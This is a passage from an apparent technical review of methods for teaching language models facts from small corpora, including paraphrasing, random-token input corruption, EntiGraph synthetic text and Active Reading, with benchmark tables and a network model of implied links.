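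A larger batch might instead postpone the decline. When the documents' share of a batch falls to a quarter, so does their share of the average loss, and each exposure then probably changes the model less. Chang and colleagues found some evidence for this in a different experiment. When they cut their batch from 2,048 passages to 128, each exposure to an invented passage raised the probability of its facts by more. If larger batches only delay the decline, a longer run on repeated text would still end in collapse, and paraphrases would help again.

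Larger batches barely improved scores on factual probes for models trained on repeated text. Even so, the advantage of paraphrases shrank, and at a batch size of 256, repeated text did better than paraphrases for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Lee's team suggests that the extra general data dilutes what the model learns from the paraphrases.

The choice of measure may explain part of the reversal. It is a reversal in log-probability, which favours training text that resembles the test sentence. In another of the team's experiments, with all 36 documents and the 7-billion-parameter model, the best multiple-choice score on factual questions was 38.9% with paraphrases and 38.0% with the original. When the team gave both conditions extra copies of the text, the scores were 40.3% and 39.9%. The same kind of small, inconsistent difference appears at a batch size of 1,024, when the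 model resumed its original pretraining schedule:

| Training text | Factual, log-probability | Factual, multiple choice | Inference, log-probability | Inference, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model as it was) | −16.30 | 34.3% | −14.79 | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | −12.53 | 41.7% |

The multiple-choice test has 322 inference questions, so the 0.4-point gap in the last column is about one question. With batches this large and 100 exposures, paraphrasing made no practical difference.

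The learning rate has a similar effect. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter model at peak rates of 0.00002, 0.00004 and 0.00008, and the advantage of 49 paraphrases over the original grew with the rate on every measure. A high learning rate and a small batch both make the documents change the model more at each step, and paraphrases helped most where that change was largest.

Trainers who teach a small corpus usually work at that end of the range. Yang and colleagues, for example, used batches of 16 passages with only 10% general data, so it isn't surprising that repeated text did badly in their experiment.

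### Two findings that seemed to conflict

Lee and colleagues use batch size to reconcile two well-known results. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%, whereas Chang and colleagues, in Lee's reading, found that paraphrases made factual learning worse. By Lee's account, Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 passages and Chang's team used 2,048, which are at opposite ends of the range that Lee's team explored.

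| | Chang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Allen-Zhu and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a batch | 4.2 million | 262,000 to 1 million (batches of 64 to 256) | 49,000 |
| General data | Nearly all of the batch | About 87% to 97% | None |
| Exposures to each text | 10, spaced 100 steps apart | Up to 100, in consecutive steps | 540 |
| Starting point | Pretrained model | Pretrained model | Random weights |

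Batch size explains the direction of both results, though it isn't the only difference between them. In the work by Chang's team, the two methods ended about level because the model forgot identical copies faster, so the team did not quite find harm.

Chang and colleagues also found that the gain from training shrinks roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last exposure. With a batch of 2,048, each tenfold increase in steps meant that the model lost about 25% of its gain on sentences copied from the passage if it had read identical copies, and about 21% if it had read paraphrases. On reworded sentences, it lost 25% and 23%.

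When the team cut the batch to 128, both methods lost about 31% on copied sentences. On reworded ones, identical copies lost 29% and paraphrases 32%. If a small batch were enough to make paraphrases valuable, their advantage should have grown, but it disappeared. (The team had restarted the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the weights, which made the first steps unstable, so the small-batch figures are less reliable.)

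The number of exposures may matter more than what else is in the batch. In Lee's experiment, repeated text was still improving the model after 10 exposures and did not fail until after 20. Chang's team stopped at 10, and every exposure after the first had raised the probability of the facts by about the same amount, so repetition had not begun to lose its effect. Training ended before there was a collapse for paraphrases to prevent. The biography models read each text 540 times, with nothing else in the batch to slow the memorising.

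Lee's team changed the batch size without lengthening the runs to match, so their results don't show which of the two explanations is right. Running Chang's experiment for several hundred exposures would help show whether general data prevents overfitting or only postpones it, in which case identical copies would eventually fail even in a batch of 2,048.

### Random errors in place of paraphrases

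Paraphrasing changes wording, sentence order and length at once, and usually adds exposures too. A cleaner test of whether identical input is the problem is to vary only the input. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) do this in *KItCAT* by putting random errors into the text the model reads and leaving the words it must predict unchanged.

Ordinary training minimises the sum, over every position t in a passage, of

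−log p(s_t | s_1, …, s_(t−1))

where s_t is the token at that position. *KItCAT* minimises the sum of

−log p(s_t | s̃_1, …, s̃_(t−1))

where s̃ is a copy of the passage in which each token has, say, a 15% chance of turning into something else. The program draws new errors in every epoch. On one pass the model might read "The Ostrand violin press runs on" and on another "The Ostrand 12 press cloud on", and in both cases it has to predict *castor*. The six tokens before *castor* come through intact on about 38% of passes. A stretch of 100 tokens practically never does.

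The team tried four kinds of error:

- a random token from the vocabulary
- a special token that marks a gap (a *mask*)
- a plausible substitute that a second language model chooses, such as *support* for *lead*
- masks on the most informative keywords only

They tested these on material similar to the private manual. Two of the corpora are IBM technical books of 25,000 and 78,000 tokens. The others are 85,000 tokens about the invented companies from *Knowledge-Instruct* and a set of Wikipedia pages about little-known subjects. They trained for up to 64 epochs with LoRA, kept the version of each model that did best on validation questions, and had another model grade the answers. The figures are the percentage of questions Mistral 7B answered correctly.

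| Training | Book 1 | Book 2 | Companies | Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 11.8 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary | 29.7 | 14.6 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 17.6 |
| Keywords masked | 35.3 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 12.1 | 19.6 |
| Plausible substitutes | 31.5 | 17.0 | 21.2 | 22.1 | 23.0 |
| Random masks | 38.3 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| Random tokens | 43.5 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 20.2 | 27.7 |

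Random tokens raised the average by ten points without any new sentences. Ordinary training raised the untrained model's score by only four points, so Mistral missed most of what it could learn from these documents when the input never changed.

Corrupting the training text with random tokens or masks delayed overfitting. On held-out questions and answers about the companies, the validation loss under ordinary training reached its lowest point within seven epochs and then rose sharply, while with random tokens or masks it stayed stable for the rest of training. The models trained on corrupted text also reached higher peak scores. The team kept the best version of each model, so this improvement did not come only from avoiding the late decline.

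The gain was much smaller for the other models. Random masks raised the average for Qwen3 14B from 17.8% to 19.9%, and for Llama 2 7B from 13.9% to 14.8%. Random tokens lowered the score on the Wikipedia questions for both models, from 8.0% to 6.3% and from 11.3% to 9.3%. So the claim that the method consistently beats ordinary training is too strong, and only one model showed the ten-point gain.

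The scores are also noisy. When the team tried different error rates on the first IBM book, the best score with random tokens was 39.5%, four points below the figure in the table. Rates of 15% to 30% generally worked best. On the companies, a 5% rate was too low to prevent overfitting, and a 50% rate seems to have left too little of the text to learn from.

### What the errors leave to paraphrasing

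Pulivarthi and colleagues also compared corrupted input with paraphrases, using Mistral and the invented companies. The compute figures are their estimates, in quadrillions of arithmetic operations.

| Training text | Cost of writing paraphrases | Cost of training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20 | 13.6% |
| Original, random masks | 0 | 30 | 27.6% |
| Tenfold set of paraphrases | 75 | 123 | 27.4% |
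| Tenfold set of paraphrases, random masks | 75 | 222 | 43.4% |

Training on the original text with random masks worked as well as training on the paraphrases and took about 15% of the total compute. But the comparison may understate how well paraphrasing can work. The tenfold set has only 4.7 times as many tokens as the original, so the average version is less than half as long and may leave out facts.

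The compute used for training also gives a rough count of how many passes over each kind of text were useful. Assuming four operations per parameter for each token, the best model trained on the original text had made about 8 passes over it without masks and about 12 with them. The best model trained on paraphrases had made about 11 passes over the whole larger set without masks and about 20 with them. Masks therefore lengthened useful training by about half on the original and nearly doubled it on the paraphrases.

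Paraphrases still added 16 points over masking, which suggests that identical input is only part of the problem. A corrupted copy of a sentence gives the fact in the same order and grammar, and where the page calls the press "it", the copy doesn't put the name back. Errors also fall on the name as often as on any other word. At a rate of 15%, both tokens of "Ostrand 12" survive on about 72% of passes, and so do the two tokens of "runs on". The model learns not to depend too heavily on any one cue, but it doesn't learn that the name is the cue that matters. A set of paraphrases usually keeps the name throughout while varying words like "runs on".

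The weaker results from masking keywords fit this explanation, since the most informative words in a document about a company probably include the company's name. Hiding the name trains the model to predict the facts without it. The evidence is thin, though, because masking keywords was the worst of the four methods for Mistral but about as good as random masks for the other two models.

Corrupted input might also add much less to a training recipe that already included plenty of general data and heavy weight decay. Pulivarthi and colleagues describe no general data in their training, and they did not try heavy weight decay. Lee's results suggest that plenty of general data would have made ordinary training more stable, and heavy weight decay delays overfitting in models trained from scratch.

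### Memorising continues

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested the same method on a model of 150 million parameters, trained from scratch on 75 million tokens of web text for 100 epochs. With unchanged text, the held-out loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16, then rose. Replacing 15% of the tokens delayed the minimum to epoch 28 and lowered it to 3.841 with random tokens and 3.910 with masks. Chen and colleagues suggest that random tokens work better because a mask shows where a word is missing, while the model has to work out from context that a random word is wrong.

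Some other ways of varying the text also delayed overfitting, but not all did. Training on half of the passages from right to left moved the best epoch from 16 to 32, with a loss of 3.910. Cutting a passage into three blocks and moving the middle one to the end, so that the model had to fill the gap, left the best epoch at 16. The loss at that epoch was 3.947, slightly lower than with the unchanged text, but it then rose so steeply that it was higher by epoch 40.

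The gains shrink when the trainer has already taken other steps against overfitting. Xu and colleagues gained only about 0.03 from adding masked copies to well-tuned weight decay, even with their largest model. The tokens on which the masks helped most were often ordinary words such as *and* or *of*, which were hard to predict because the preceding text contained rare names, mixed scripts or fragments of web code. This fits the idea that masks stop a model from relying on oddities in the preceding text. But most of these tokens are not facts, so a lower loss on them is weak evidence of better recall.

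It is tempting to conclude that corrupted input works by preventing memorisation. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, found that it doesn't. They trained models on artificial sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it, so that they could calculate H, the lowest loss any model could reach on new sequences. They then split the final held-out loss into four parts:

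L_final = H + (L_abund − H) + (L_min − L_abund) + (L_final − L_min)

L_abund is the loss the same model reaches with abundant data, and L_min is the lowest loss it reaches on the small training set. The last term is the rise in loss after that low point, which comes with memorising.

On two of the three kinds of sequence analysed, replacing 15% of the input with random tokens cut the last term by about 60% and left L_min unchanged. The random tokens reduced the damage that memorising did to predictions on new text, but the models memorised at least as much as before. Their training loss still fell far below H, which is only possible by memorising, and they could reproduce more of the 50-token stretches from their training text word for word than before.

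On Korean and Japanese web text, random tokens removed a little over a third of the rise in loss. They lowered the best loss by less than 0.1 and delayed it from about epoch 4.4 to about 5.4, which is a small gain for a trainer who would have stopped at the best epoch anyway. On the Korean text, random tokens removed 53% of the rise for a model with 134 million parameters but only 35% for one with 336 million. Xu's team found the opposite trend, with masks helping larger models more, so it's hard to say what either result implies for a model with 7 billion parameters.

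Random errors have a cost too, because a model that can't trust the previous word does best to hedge. Shin and Kim write its best prediction as

Q = αP + (1 − α)π

When some of the words a model reads have been replaced at random, its prediction mixes the true distribution of the next token after the word it has read with the average distribution over the whole corpus. The more often the input is wrong, the closer the prediction moves to the average. On text where the next token is nearly certain, such as a form with fixed fields, the average is a very poor guess, so predictions get much worse. In ordinary text the effect is small, because a random word usually looks out of place and the model can detect that it is wrong.

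Random tokens clearly raised the final loss on one of the ten real corpora that Shin and Kim tried. That corpus, the most repetitive of the ten, was a set of census records that a program had written in a fixed format. Much of an equipment manual is ordinary prose, but a parts list or a table of settings looks more like the census records, so random tokens could do more harm than good on those pages.

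## Relations that no paraphrase states

Varied wording and random errors both delay overfitting, but neither adds information that the source text doesn't state. Suppose the manual contains three sentences, each on a different page: "The north shed houses the Ostrand 12 press." "The Ostrand 12 runs on castor oil." "Castor oil must stay above 5 °C." Together they imply that somebody has to heat the north shed in winter. A hundred faithful paraphrases of each page would restate these sentences but never mention heating the shed, because a faithful paraphrase adds nothing to the page it restates.

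If test questions depend on links of this kind, paraphrases should stop helping once the model has learned the stated facts. Yang and colleagues proposed a similar explanation after repeatedly rewriting their 265 articles with the easy, medium and hard prompts, up to 38 million tokens. At that size, the model trained on paraphrases was clearly behind one trained on another kind of synthetic corpus, and it was improving more slowly as the corpus grew.

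The 2024 paper's evidence that paraphrases reach a limit is weaker than it may sound. The paper describes them as levelling off early, but Yang's thesis describes the same baseline only as scaling slowly. The paraphrase corpus also stopped at one-twelfth the size of the other synthetic corpus, so it's unclear how much a larger one would have helped. Lin and colleagues' experiment is firmer evidence of a plateau, because they continued to 3.5 billion words of paraphrases and found that accuracy had stopped rising early.

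### Writing about pairs of entities

Yang's team produced the other corpus with a method they call *EntiGraph*. An *entity* is anything a document discusses, such as a person, a place, a machine or an idea. The method has two steps, and a language model (GPT-4 in the main experiment) does the writing in both:

1. The program sends the model a document and asks for a list of its important entities.
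2. It picks two or three entities from the list, sends them back with the whole document, and asks the model to analyse how they are related in that document.

For the three sentences about the press, the list might be the north shed, the Ostrand 12, castor oil and the 5 °C limit. Four entities make six pairs, and the second step might produce sentences like these:

| Pair | What the model might write | In the source? |
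|---|---|---|
| North shed, Ostrand 12 | The Ostrand 12 stands in the north shed. | Stated |
| Ostrand 12, castor oil | The Ostrand 12 needs castor oil to run. | Stated |
| Castor oil, 5 °C | Castor oil has to stay warmer than 5 °C. | Stated |
| Ostrand 12, 5 °C | Since it runs on castor oil, the Ostrand 12 needs a room above 5 °C. | Implied |
| North shed, castor oil | The press in the north shed uses castor oil. | Implied |
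| North shed, 5 °C | The north shed needs heating in winter to protect the oil in the press. | Implied |

Half of the pairs lead the model to write something that no single sentence of the manual contains, and this results from the choice of pair. A model asked ten times to rewrite a page tends to write similar pages, whereas each new pair gives it a different relation to write about. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of entities. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, enough for 1,330 texts before the program has to reuse a combination.

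### From 1.3 million tokens to 455 million

GPT-4 generated 455 million tokens from the 1.3 million tokens of articles and books, or about 1.7 million per article. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on this synthetic corpus for two epochs, mixed with general data. Its closed-book accuracy on the four-option questions rose from 39.49% to 56.22%.

They also trained separate copies of the model on random samples of the corpus, ranging from small samples to the whole corpus. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the corpus added about the same number of points. This trend held up to 455 million tokens.

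GPT-4 could have added its own knowledge of the articles to the text it generated. That can't explain the whole gain, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% on these questions from memory, five points below the smaller model trained on its text. Yang later tested this more directly by generating the corpus with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the model being trained. Accuracy was lower at every corpus size than with GPT-4's text but rose at the same rate, and by the full 334 million tokens it had also passed GPT-4's score from memory. Paraphrases generated by Llama again did worse than its EntiGraph text.

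EntiGraph text differs from the source in wording, but so do paraphrases. The thesis measured the share of short token sequences in each kind of synthetic text that also occur in the source article:

| Length of sequence | EntiGraph | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 23.40% | 21.35% |
| 4 tokens | 3.66% | 3.04% |
| 8 tokens | 0.24% | 0.51% |
| 16 tokens | 0.00% | 0.22% |

The EntiGraph texts and the paraphrases are about equally far from the original wording, so distance from the source can't account for EntiGraph's advantage. That leaves at least two explanations. The EntiGraph texts may differ more from one another, which this measure doesn't capture, or they may contain relations that the paraphrases lack.

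The method also worked on a much smaller and more technical corpus, the 15 Coursera lecture transcripts. With 32 million synthetic tokens, accuracy on the exam questions rose from 48.26% to 53.87%. Only one of the models trained on paraphrases answered in a readable format often enough to count, so the comparison with paraphrases is limited.

### Training compared with retrieval

People with a small set of documents usually start with *retrieval* rather than training a model on them. In retrieval, a search program finds passages relevant to each question and puts them in the prompt. Yang and colleagues built a strong retrieval system that split the articles into passages, used one model to find those closest in meaning to the question and another to rank them, and gave the best ones to Llama 3 8B. They tested Llama 3 8B with and without retrieval, both before and after EntiGraph training.

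| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.49% | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.22% | 62.60% |

Training alone gained 16.7 points and retrieval alone gained 20.9, so training provided about 80% of the benefit of retrieval. Combining the two did slightly better than either alone.

The 80% figure somewhat overstates how close training comes to retrieval. The search program placed a passage from the right article among its top eight for 99.63% of questions, so the score of 60.35% was limited mostly by the small model's ability to read the passages and work out the answer. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the whole article in its prompt, so a model that reads better gets far more from retrieval than Llama did. The test does favour retrieval in one respect, because every question names the article and its author, which makes the search easy.

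The gains from the two methods have not added up in every study. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesize-on-Graph*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on synthetic text about a set of news stories and tested it on the MultiHop-RAG questions. The model scored 55.3% before training, 73.2% after training and 73.5% with retrieval alone. With both, it scored 70.7%, worse than with either one.

Continued pretraining can damage a model's ability to use what is in its prompt, as it did for Llama 2 in the 2023 experiment by Ovadia and colleagues. Yang's team mixed in general data to guard against this damage, while Jiang, Ma and colleagues don't mention any general data in their training settings. This may explain why the two teams' results differ, though they also used different models, documents and types of question.

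### A network of links

A rewritten corpus can teach a language model more than the original even when it contains no new information. Yang and colleagues suggest that EntiGraph helps by rearranging the information into a form that next-token training can use, and they built a small mathematical model to make this explanation precise.

The V entities in the corpus are points in a network, with a link from entity x to entity y if the source states a relation from x to y. The source states each possible link independently with probability p = λ/V, so each entity has about λ outgoing links on average. When the model trains on a text, it memorises the links the text states and no others. Its accuracy is the share of all V(V − 1) ordered pairs of entities whose link it has memorised.

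To generate text, the program picks an ordered pair of entities (x, y) at random in each round and looks for the shortest chain of stated links from x to y. If it finds one, it writes text that links x to every entity along the chain, including y. If no chain exists, it adds nothing in that round.

Take three entities, with A for the Ostrand 12, B for castor oil and C for the 5 °C limit. The source states A→B and B→C, which is two of the six ordered pairs, so a model trained on the source has an accuracy of 33%. Only the pair (A, C) can add anything. The other pairs either have a stated link already or, like (C, A), have no path, because the links run one way. The program picks (A, C) with probability 1/6 in each round, so after t rounds the expected accuracy is

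1/3 + (1/6)·(1 − (5/6)^t)

The figure is 36% after one round and 42% after four. It approaches but never exceeds 50%, because nothing in the source leads from C back to A.

Now put the north shed in front as a fourth entity, S, with a link S→A. Three of the twelve ordered pairs have stated links, and three more have a path: (S, B), (A, C) and (S, C). The link from S to B is easier to get than the other two, because the path from S to C passes through B on its way. The program adds it whenever it picks either (S, B) or (S, C), a chance of 2/12 per round, against 1/12 for each of the others. The expected accuracy is

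3/12 + (3/12)·[1 − (1/3)(10/12)^t − (2/3)(11/12)^t]

Two exponentials now decay at different speeds. In a large network there are many speeds, and Yang's team show that the accuracy approaches

p + C·(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t)

Here a_k is the chance that a round adds a link of type k, μ(k) is the share of missing links of that type, and C is the share of pairs with a path between them. Links that lie on many paths are added earlier than links at the far ends of long chains. Accuracy therefore grows quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off when the model has every link that the source implies.

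How high it levels off depends on λ. Start from a random entity and follow its stated links outward. Sometimes the trail soon ends, because the entities it reaches have no links of their own. If ρ is the probability of this, then

ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

since a trail dies only if every trail that branches off it dies too. For λ = 2, the solution is about 0.203. A path from x to y usually exists if the trail leading out of x doesn't die and the trail leading back from y doesn't either, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)² = 0.797², or about 63%.

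| Average stated links per entity (λ) | Share of pairs the source connects |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 34% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 88% |

With two stated links per entity, no amount of synthetic text could bring this hypothetical model above 63%, because more than a third of the pairs have no chain connecting them. The limit rises sharply if the source states more links per entity.

### How far the model of links can be trusted

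The formula fits the measured accuracies closely, from the smallest sample up to 455 million tokens, but a sum of many exponentials with adjustable weights can fit almost any curve that rises and gradually flattens. Yang and colleagues note that, in their middle phase, other steadily slowing curves satisfy the same bounds as the logarithm. The formula's more specific prediction is a ceiling on accuracy, which their experiment never reached.

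Some of the imaginary model's assumptions are clearly wrong. In the real experiment, training on the source lowered accuracy and paraphrases raised it, whereas the imaginary model learns every stated link the first time it reads the source and gains nothing from paraphrases. EntiGraph texts also repeat stated facts in new wording, with the entities' names close to the facts, and that alone would help. So some of EntiGraph's gain probably comes from teaching stated links better, which the formula leaves out.

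The one-way links are also too strict. They match the reversal curse, but a language model writing about castor oil and the Ostrand 12 can easily mention either one first. If the program could follow links in both directions, the ceiling would rise from 63% to 96% for λ = 2, and from 50% to 100% in the example with three entities.

The formula also overestimates what EntiGraph can do, because it treats the whole corpus as a single network. EntiGraph works on one document at a time, so it can't follow a path that starts in one document and ends in another.

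The most important assumption is that a language model never infers links that its training text doesn't state. If a model that had learned A→B and B→C could work out A→C when asked, there would be less reason to state A→C in the text.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tests this almost directly. A *hop* is one step from fact to fact, and *latent* reasoning is reasoning the model does without writing anything down. Four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, were fine-tuned on invented facts and then asked questions that needed two of them. All four had learned the separate facts perfectly. They answered new two-hop questions well when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In that case, the loss on the correct answers was no lower than on random ones.

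Combining facts is part of the difficulty, even when the model doesn't have to recall them from memory. In the November 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu put all the facts in the prompt. Of the test's seven short sentences, three give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for a birth year that takes two steps to find. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%. Even after pretraining on a trillion tokens, no model of up to 8 billion parameters reliably beat that. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers (the standard design for language models) reached about 50% when the prompt held nothing else, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when it also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Larger models may well do better.

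So the assumption is nearly right for a model that answers immediately, but wrong for one that reasons first. A model that has learned the three sentences about the press can work out that the shed needs heating if it first recalls the press, then the oil, then the limit. If it has to answer immediately, it needs a training text that states the conclusion.

This makes the original result harder to interpret, because Yang's team let their models reason before choosing an option. On that test, a model that had learned every stated fact well could have inferred many of the implied ones. Written-out links could still help, for instance by letting the model recall a relation directly when it would not have recalled the intermediate fact. But the network of links can't be the whole explanation. None of these experiments ran the cleaner test, which would train one model on texts about pairs that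 the source links directly and another on texts about pairs that it links only through a third entity.

After training the model to follow instructions, Yang and colleagues also asked it to compare the journalist David Plotz's article on American dentistry with his piece on the film *Fight Club*. It wrote a comparison, although no EntiGraph text had covered two articles at once. This is a single example, which the team call artificial, so it shows little about how often such comparisons would be right.

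### Later tests

Later comparisons have found a smaller gap between implied links and paraphrases than the first comparison did. Pulivarthi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the 85,000 tokens about invented companies. The model answered 24.5% of questions correctly with EntiGraph text amounting to five times the source text, and 22.4% with paraphrases amounting to nine times the source text. But the same study reports 27.4% for another set of paraphrases, so a two-point difference could easily be noise, and random masks on the source text alone did as well as either method. Yang's team also used far more EntiGraph text, 350 times the source.

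*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) compares several prompts for the same purpose, without EntiGraph. Qwen2.5 7B wrote training text about a short passage, trained on the two together, and then answered questions about the passage from memory. One prompt asked for a list of things the passage implies, directly or indirectly, and two others asked for a longer list. Another asked for the passage rewritten in a few different ways.

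| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% |
| Passage and a list of implications | 39.7% |
| Passage and a long list of implications | 49.3% |
| Passage and a very long list of implications | 45.0% |
| Passage and rewrites | 49.4% |

Rewrites did as well as the best list of implications. After the experimenters trained the model to write the kinds of text that had raised its scores, rewrites scored 55.6%, against 51.8% for the long list of implications and 52.1% for the very long one. Asking for a longer list had made more difference than asking for implications at all.

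This fits the idea of stated and implied links fairly well, because the questions come from SQuAD, a reading test with relatively simple passages that contain the answers. Implied links add little when the questions don't require them. For someone with a manual, the choice therefore depends on what people will ask. If they want to know which oil the press takes, good paraphrases may be enough. If they ask where the press can stand, the implied links matter more, especially if the model has to answer without reasoning.

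MultiHop-RAG should be a better test of implied links, since answering its questions requires facts from more than one story. Jiang, Ma and colleagues found that EntiGraph text improved accuracy on it only a little, and that accuracy flattened or fell once the synthetic corpus exceeded 1.5 times the size of the original. They attribute these poor results to EntiGraph connecting entities only within a document, a limitation that the network formula does not account for.

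Their own method connects entities across the corpus. It links entities that appear in the same paragraph, then follows these links to collect paragraphs from different documents that resemble the starting one. GPT-4o-mini then writes a passage connecting these paragraphs, followed by a question and a reasoned answer. For entities that few paths reach, it instead writes a comparison with another such entity. After training on generated text 4.5 times the size of the original corpus, the model scored 74.1%, up from 55.3%. Here too, training on the original text made the model worse.

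The comparison isn't quite fair to EntiGraph. Unlike EntiGraph's texts, the rival texts contain questions with worked answers, so some of the gap may come from practice at answering questions. The amount of generated text was also small again, at most nine times the size of the corpus. On the QuALITY articles, where each question concerns a single text, EntiGraph did slightly better than the new method, even though the team had restricted the new method to paths within one article.

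Jiang and Ma's team also varied the length of the walk. At 4.5 times the corpus, one-hop paths gave 74.0%, two-hop paths 71.9% and three-hop paths 69.3%. At nine times, an equal mixture of one-hop and two-hop paths did best, with 76.1%, against 70.7% for three hops. Longer chains helped less, although the network formula gives a link at the end of a long chain the same weight as any other. Perhaps this is because few of the test questions need more than two steps, or because a text that has to connect four distant paragraphs contains weaker claims.

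## Questions, explanations and study notes as training text

Someone studying the manual for an exam might write quiz questions, draw up a table of which press takes which oil, or explain to a colleague why the north shed needs a heater. A language model can write all of these as training text. They change the form of the content as well as its wording, and in most experiments they have raised recall more than paraphrases did, sometimes by a lot, though it is much less clear why they work.

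### Letting the model choose how to study

Most teams decide in advance what kind of text they want. Lin and colleagues leave the choice to the writer model, in a method they call *Active Reading*. It has two stages:

1. The program sends the model a document and asks for study strategies that suit that particular document.
2. It sends the document again with one of the strategies and asks the model to apply it. The result becomes a training text.

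One of their examples is the Wikipedia article on the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize. The model proposed a timeline of the winners, a song containing their names, and associations with people or events the reader already knows. It then used association to connect John Hopfield, the 2009 winner, with the Hopfield network, a type of neural network.

The team wrote two prompts for the first stage. The general one asks for ways to learn and remember everything in the document, and the task-specific one also describes the upcoming test, such as a trivia competition. The model first lists questions that cover the whole document, then writes a strategy for memorising the kind of information needed to answer each one. Lin and colleagues expected this to produce more varied texts, because each question draws attention to a different part of the page.

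They compared Active Reading with a simpler method, *synthetic questions*, in which the writer model lists every question that can be answered from the document, with a short answer after each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each method and tested it on FinanceBench and SimpleWikiQA, their name for the 3,449 SimpleQA questions with a Wikipedia source. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

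| Training text, or help at test time | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, fact-finding | FinanceBench, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic questions | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, task-specific prompt | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| Paraphrases, questions and Active Reading together | 66.7 | 64.5 | 26.1 |
| Untrained 8B model with the document in its prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |
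| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the document in its prompt | 90.6 | 92.5 | 57.4 |

On SimpleWikiQA, training on questions nearly doubled the 25.7% score reached with paraphrases, and Active Reading raised it further. Adding paraphrases and questions to the Active Reading texts barely improved the score.

The model trained with Active Reading did as well from memory as the untrained model did when given the right document. This is a weak comparison, because a small model without instruction training is bad at answering questions from a document. The 70-billion-parameter model, given the same documents, answered nine in ten of the same questions correctly. On FinanceBench, even the small model did far better with the document than any trained model did without it.

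Synthetic questions did about as well as paraphrases on the fact-finding part of FinanceBench (44.2% against 43.9%) but 22 points better on SimpleWikiQA, probably because SimpleWikiQA closely resembles the training text. The team's prompt gives the writer model example questions, such as one about the native range of the European fan worm, and SimpleQA consists of similar short questions. Describing the test to the writer model didn't reliably help. The task-specific prompt did three points better than the general one on trivia but nearly five points worse on fact-finding in company accounts.

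### When the curves flatten

Lin and colleagues also trained models on random samples of each corpus to see how accuracy changed with corpus size. With paraphrases, accuracy levelled off early. Synthetic questions worked well in small samples, but accuracy then levelled off too. With Active Reading, accuracy was still rising at 4 billion words.

Every run had the same number of steps, so a model with a smaller corpus repeated it more often. At two tokens for every one and a half words, a run covers the full 4 billion words a little under twice and a sample of half a billion words about fourteen times. A flat curve means that a new paraphrase helped the model no more than another pass over an old one, whereas new study notes still helped more than repeating old ones.

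A writer model can produce only a limited number of different questions about one page, and *WRAP++* (2026) gives a sense of that limit. The usual method of writing questions from one document at a time produced about 5.4 billion tokens from a Wikipedia corpus. Extra prompts, including one to cover every fact, raised this to 17.4 billion. The project's own method, which is not confined to single documents, produced 82.7 billion.

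The length of the documents also affects how much the choice of method matters. Tang and colleagues compared several methods on their 200 Wikipedia passages, which average only about 150 tokens, using 120 million tokens of training text for each method.

| Training text (Qwen2.5 7B) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| Paraphrases | 86.9% |
| Synthetic questions | 89.6% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 90.3% |
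| Seven fixed prompts | 91.3% |
| None, but with the passage in the prompt | 91.4% |

The gap between paraphrases and Active Reading was 38 points in the experiment by Lin's team and 3 points in this one. With about 600,000 tokens written from each short passage, even paraphrases brought the model close to the score it reached with the passage in its prompt, so a better method could add little.

The seven prompts in the table are Tang's own and stay the same for every document. They ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, critical-thinking questions, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. On the longer articles of QuALITY, with 455 million tokens, this set reached 57.0%, against 52.3% for synthetic questions and 51.8% for Active Reading, all written by the same model. To find out why, Tang and colleagues trained a separate model on the output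 of each strategy for five of the articles. Many of the strategies invented through Active Reading failed to improve the model or made it worse, though five articles are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### All of Wikipedia

When Lin and colleagues added Active Reading texts about other articles to the texts about the SimpleWikiQA pages, recall of the original pages fell sharply, even though the enlarged set was still less than 2% of Wikipedia.

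They raised the learning rate thirtyfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0003, because they suspected that the low rate left the model too little freedom to take in so many facts. The higher rate damaged abilities the model already had, so they also mixed in much more general data. Then they ran a series of experiments in which the model always trained for the equivalent of 5,000 steps on the original pages while the amount of other text grew. In the shortest run, the original pages filled 80% of the batches and training took 6,250 steps. In the longest, they filled 2.5% and training took 200,000 steps, with the remainder split evenly between other Wikipedia texts and general data.

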